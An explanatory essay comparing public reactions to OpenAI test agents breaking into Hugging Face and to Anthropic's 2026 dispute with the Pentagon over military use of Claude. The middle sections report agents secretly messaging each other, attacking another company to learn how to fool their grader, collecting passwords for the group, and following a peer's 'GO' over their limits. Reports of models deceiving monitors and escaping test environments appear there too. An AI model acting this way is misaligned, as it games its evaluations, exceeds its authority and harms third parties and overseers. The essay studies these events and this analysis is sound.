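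The court did not settle who was telling the truth about their motives. Judge Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". On 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but she accepted it and dismissed his claims, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original non-profit structure. They also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted unfairly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

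## Two events of 2026: agents that attacked Hugging Face and a dispute over military use

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. A few months earlier, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense had fought over what the military could ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude had not attacked anyone.

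If people worry about existential risk from AI because of misaligned goals, the break-in should have made them more worried and the dispute should not have. If they worry because of who owns AI and how it is used, the dispute should have made them more worried, and the break-in should have mattered mainly to those who blamed OpenAI's management.

### What the agents did

To test how well several of its models could hack, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises in which they had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and many of their tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the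 incident.

OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, so they should not have been able to communicate. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% quickly joined.

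The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how OpenAI graded the exercises. Many could already produce the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would reject an answer they had not obtained in the intended way. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would help them fool it. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they got the answer, so the attack did not raise their scores.

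Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. Those that joined did so because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. A few refused. One agent had doubts but went ahead after taking another agent's post of "GO" as authorisation.

The attack on Hugging Face closely fits the argument from misaligned goals. OpenAI compares the agents to the boat-racing system that Carlsmith also describes. It also found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and started collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. In 2023 Hadshar found no real-world examples of AI systems seeking power, and the agents' behavior comes close to being one. But the agents' instructions in the exercises were to hack something, which makes it less surprising that they hacked something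 else. They also sought access in order to pass a test, which is a much more limited aim than ruling people.

The investigation had serious limits. Wijk and colleagues could not question the model mainly responsible, and it was not their job to find out how its behaviour arose or whether it would have done anything worse. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post about the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, still argued that nobody should call such a report independent. The report's count of agents is probably close to right, but the agents' motives are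 less certain because the evidence for them is what the agents wrote while reasoning.

### A warning shot or a company's negligence

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It said highly capable agents could now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", and that today's models made loss-of-control incidents possible. These warnings concern misalignment, but OpenAI also warned that other people might deliberately use similar systems for attacks. It paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold.

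OpenAI's account also contains plenty of evidence against its own management. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages in late May. OpenAI's current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but the company had not applied the monitors it had at the time to these tests. In a later test, giving a model the instructions and software it has in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

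State officials focused on these failures. In a letter sent by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) in August, a group of state attorneys general complained that OpenAI had "failed to confirm" that its test environment was isolated. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said in a statement from her office that OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool attacked another company. Alabama then opened its own investigation (Insurance Journal, 2026).

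California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and his office's press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), refers to OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Bonta also said the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

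The lawsuit blames OpenAI, but the danger it describes is misaligned AI. Bonta wrote that OpenAI had developed models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta does not accuse OpenAI of telling its agents to attack anyone. His position is therefore a version of the mixed one, in which a company in a hurry builds systems that it can't control.

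Both sides also had practical reasons for describing the incident as they did. Bonta can sue a company but not a model, so he had to show that the company had done something wrong, whatever he feared most. OpenAI looks better if the cause is a problem that every laboratory has. Its spokesman said the lawsuit singled the company out over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified.

He had some evidence for this. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. If agents misbehave at every company, replacing OpenAI's managers would probably not solve the problem. But these companies all compete, so we can't tell from the incidents whether a laboratory with no rivals would have the same problem.

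### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The company did not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, says that on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree.

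Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the same day that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. He said it wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" and to stop Anthropic from "jeopardizing critical military operations". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), officials threatened both to blacklist the company and to force it to hand over its technology. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since they treated Anthropic as a security risk but Claude as essential to national security.

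On 3 March Hegseth declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department had relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. In August a federal judge in California called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*).

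Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case.

Anthropic's two limits address different concerns. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei says that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This concern is about who controls AI and how it is used, because AI that followed instructions better would make the problem worse.

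Amodei's main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is "not reliable enough" for them, a technical problem he offered to help the department work on. He added that, without proper oversight, nobody could rely on such weapons to exercise the judgement that professional troops do. This resembles Forethought's worry about soldiers who cannot refuse an order, but Amodei mentioned the danger to troops and civilians, not a coup.

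The Pentagon was also concerned about control, because a private company might decide what the armed forces could do. So both sides thought it mattered who has the final say over a powerful AI system, but they disagreed about who that should be.

### How people reacted to each event

The two events led people to name different dangers and ask for different things.

| Event | Who reacted | Danger they named | What they wanted or did |
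|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | OpenAI | Misaligned agents and loss of control | Paused some training and increased monitoring |
| Break-in | METR | Misbehaviour with unexplained motives | Deeper investigations, ideally by independent researchers |
| Break-in | California | A reckless company with models it can't control | Court orders, loss of profits and fines |
| Dispute | Anthropic | Mass surveillance and unreliable weapons | Two limits on military use |
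| Dispute | The Pentagon | A company interfering with operations | Access for all lawful purposes |

People were much more likely to talk about losing control of AI after the break-in than during the dispute. Amodei used the word "existential" in February, but only to describe the importance of using AI to defend democracies against their autocratic enemies. If he meant it literally, he was worried about the wrong countries having the best AI, which is a concern about who controls AI. He may only have meant "very important".

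Letters from AI company staff differed in a similar way. On the day Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand, more than 100 Google workers asked their company's chief scientist for similar limits on how one customer, the military, could use its Gemini models (Fortune, 2026). *Pacing the Frontier*, published a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, asked for tools to slow automated AI research at every company. The two explanations roughly predict this difference, since people who fear AI's owners would want limits on its use, while people who fear the AI itself would want limits on every developer.

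The timing of *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence than it seems, because the letter does not mention the break-in and its organisers may well have started work before they knew about it. Mowshowitz lists Amodei among the signers. Amodei had fought the Pentagon over the use of obedient AI five months earlier, and the letter warns about systems that people might not be able to control. So one person can have both concerns and express whichever one fits the occasion.

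Mowshowitz was one of a few people who described how the break-in affected their views. He wrote that before it he would have opposed forcing AI companies to slow down. Afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might have to stop and fix "severe misalignment problems", and that its competitors should check whether they needed to do the same. He had already believed in the existential risk for years, so the break-in seems to have changed what he wanted done more than what he feared.

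Other specialists had little reason to become more worried because they already expected such events. The moderator who featured the METR report on LessWrong wrote that what it described "was already predicted long ago", but still found it terrifying. The details still surprised people. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators recalls hearing that agents had left notes for each other and suspecting that this was a garbled account of something harmless.

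After the attack, Hugging Face's chief executive called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Transparency would help expose both misaligned models and careless companies, so his request does not show which he feared more.

### Polls and other news

The polls described in earlier sections cannot show whether either event made the public more afraid of extinction, because none asked the same question shortly before and shortly after the event. YouGov asked about the end of the human race while the Pentagon dispute was in the news, and Quinnipiac asked about human survival in September, but their questions were too different to compare, and the polls were six months apart, with other news in between.

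The Engagious focus groups come closest to a before-and-after comparison, but most participants first learned of the break-in from the script. This suggests that a national poll could have missed the effect of the break-in even with identical questions. Suppose 30% of the public had heard of it, and that fear of extinction rose by 10 percentage points among them and stayed the same among everyone else. The national figure would rise by only 3 points, and two polls of 1,000 people each can easily differ by 4 points by chance.

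The two stories also overlapped in time. OpenAI and METR published their reports on 26 August, and news that a judge had ruled for Anthropic came two days later. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and its researchers' warnings about extinction were soon widely reported. The appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, five days before Quinnipiac published its poll. An American who became more worried about AI that month could have been reacting to any of these events.

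Anger at OpenAI had other sources. Before California sued over the break-in, at least eight states had sued the company, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and given adults dangerous medical advice. People who blamed OpenAI for the break-in may already have distrusted the company for months because of those cases.

Even with perfect polls, the two events would not be a fair test, because only one of the feared things happened. The agents broke into another company, while the Pentagon and Anthropic argued about surveillance and weapons that the Pentagon said it had no interest in. Most people find a real attack more frightening than a contract dispute. A closer match for the break-in would be an army using obedient AI to track down its government's opponents. If people reacted to that by talking about lost privacy but not about a permanent dictatorship, it would be much better evidence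 that fear of the people who control AI does not drive concern about existential risk.
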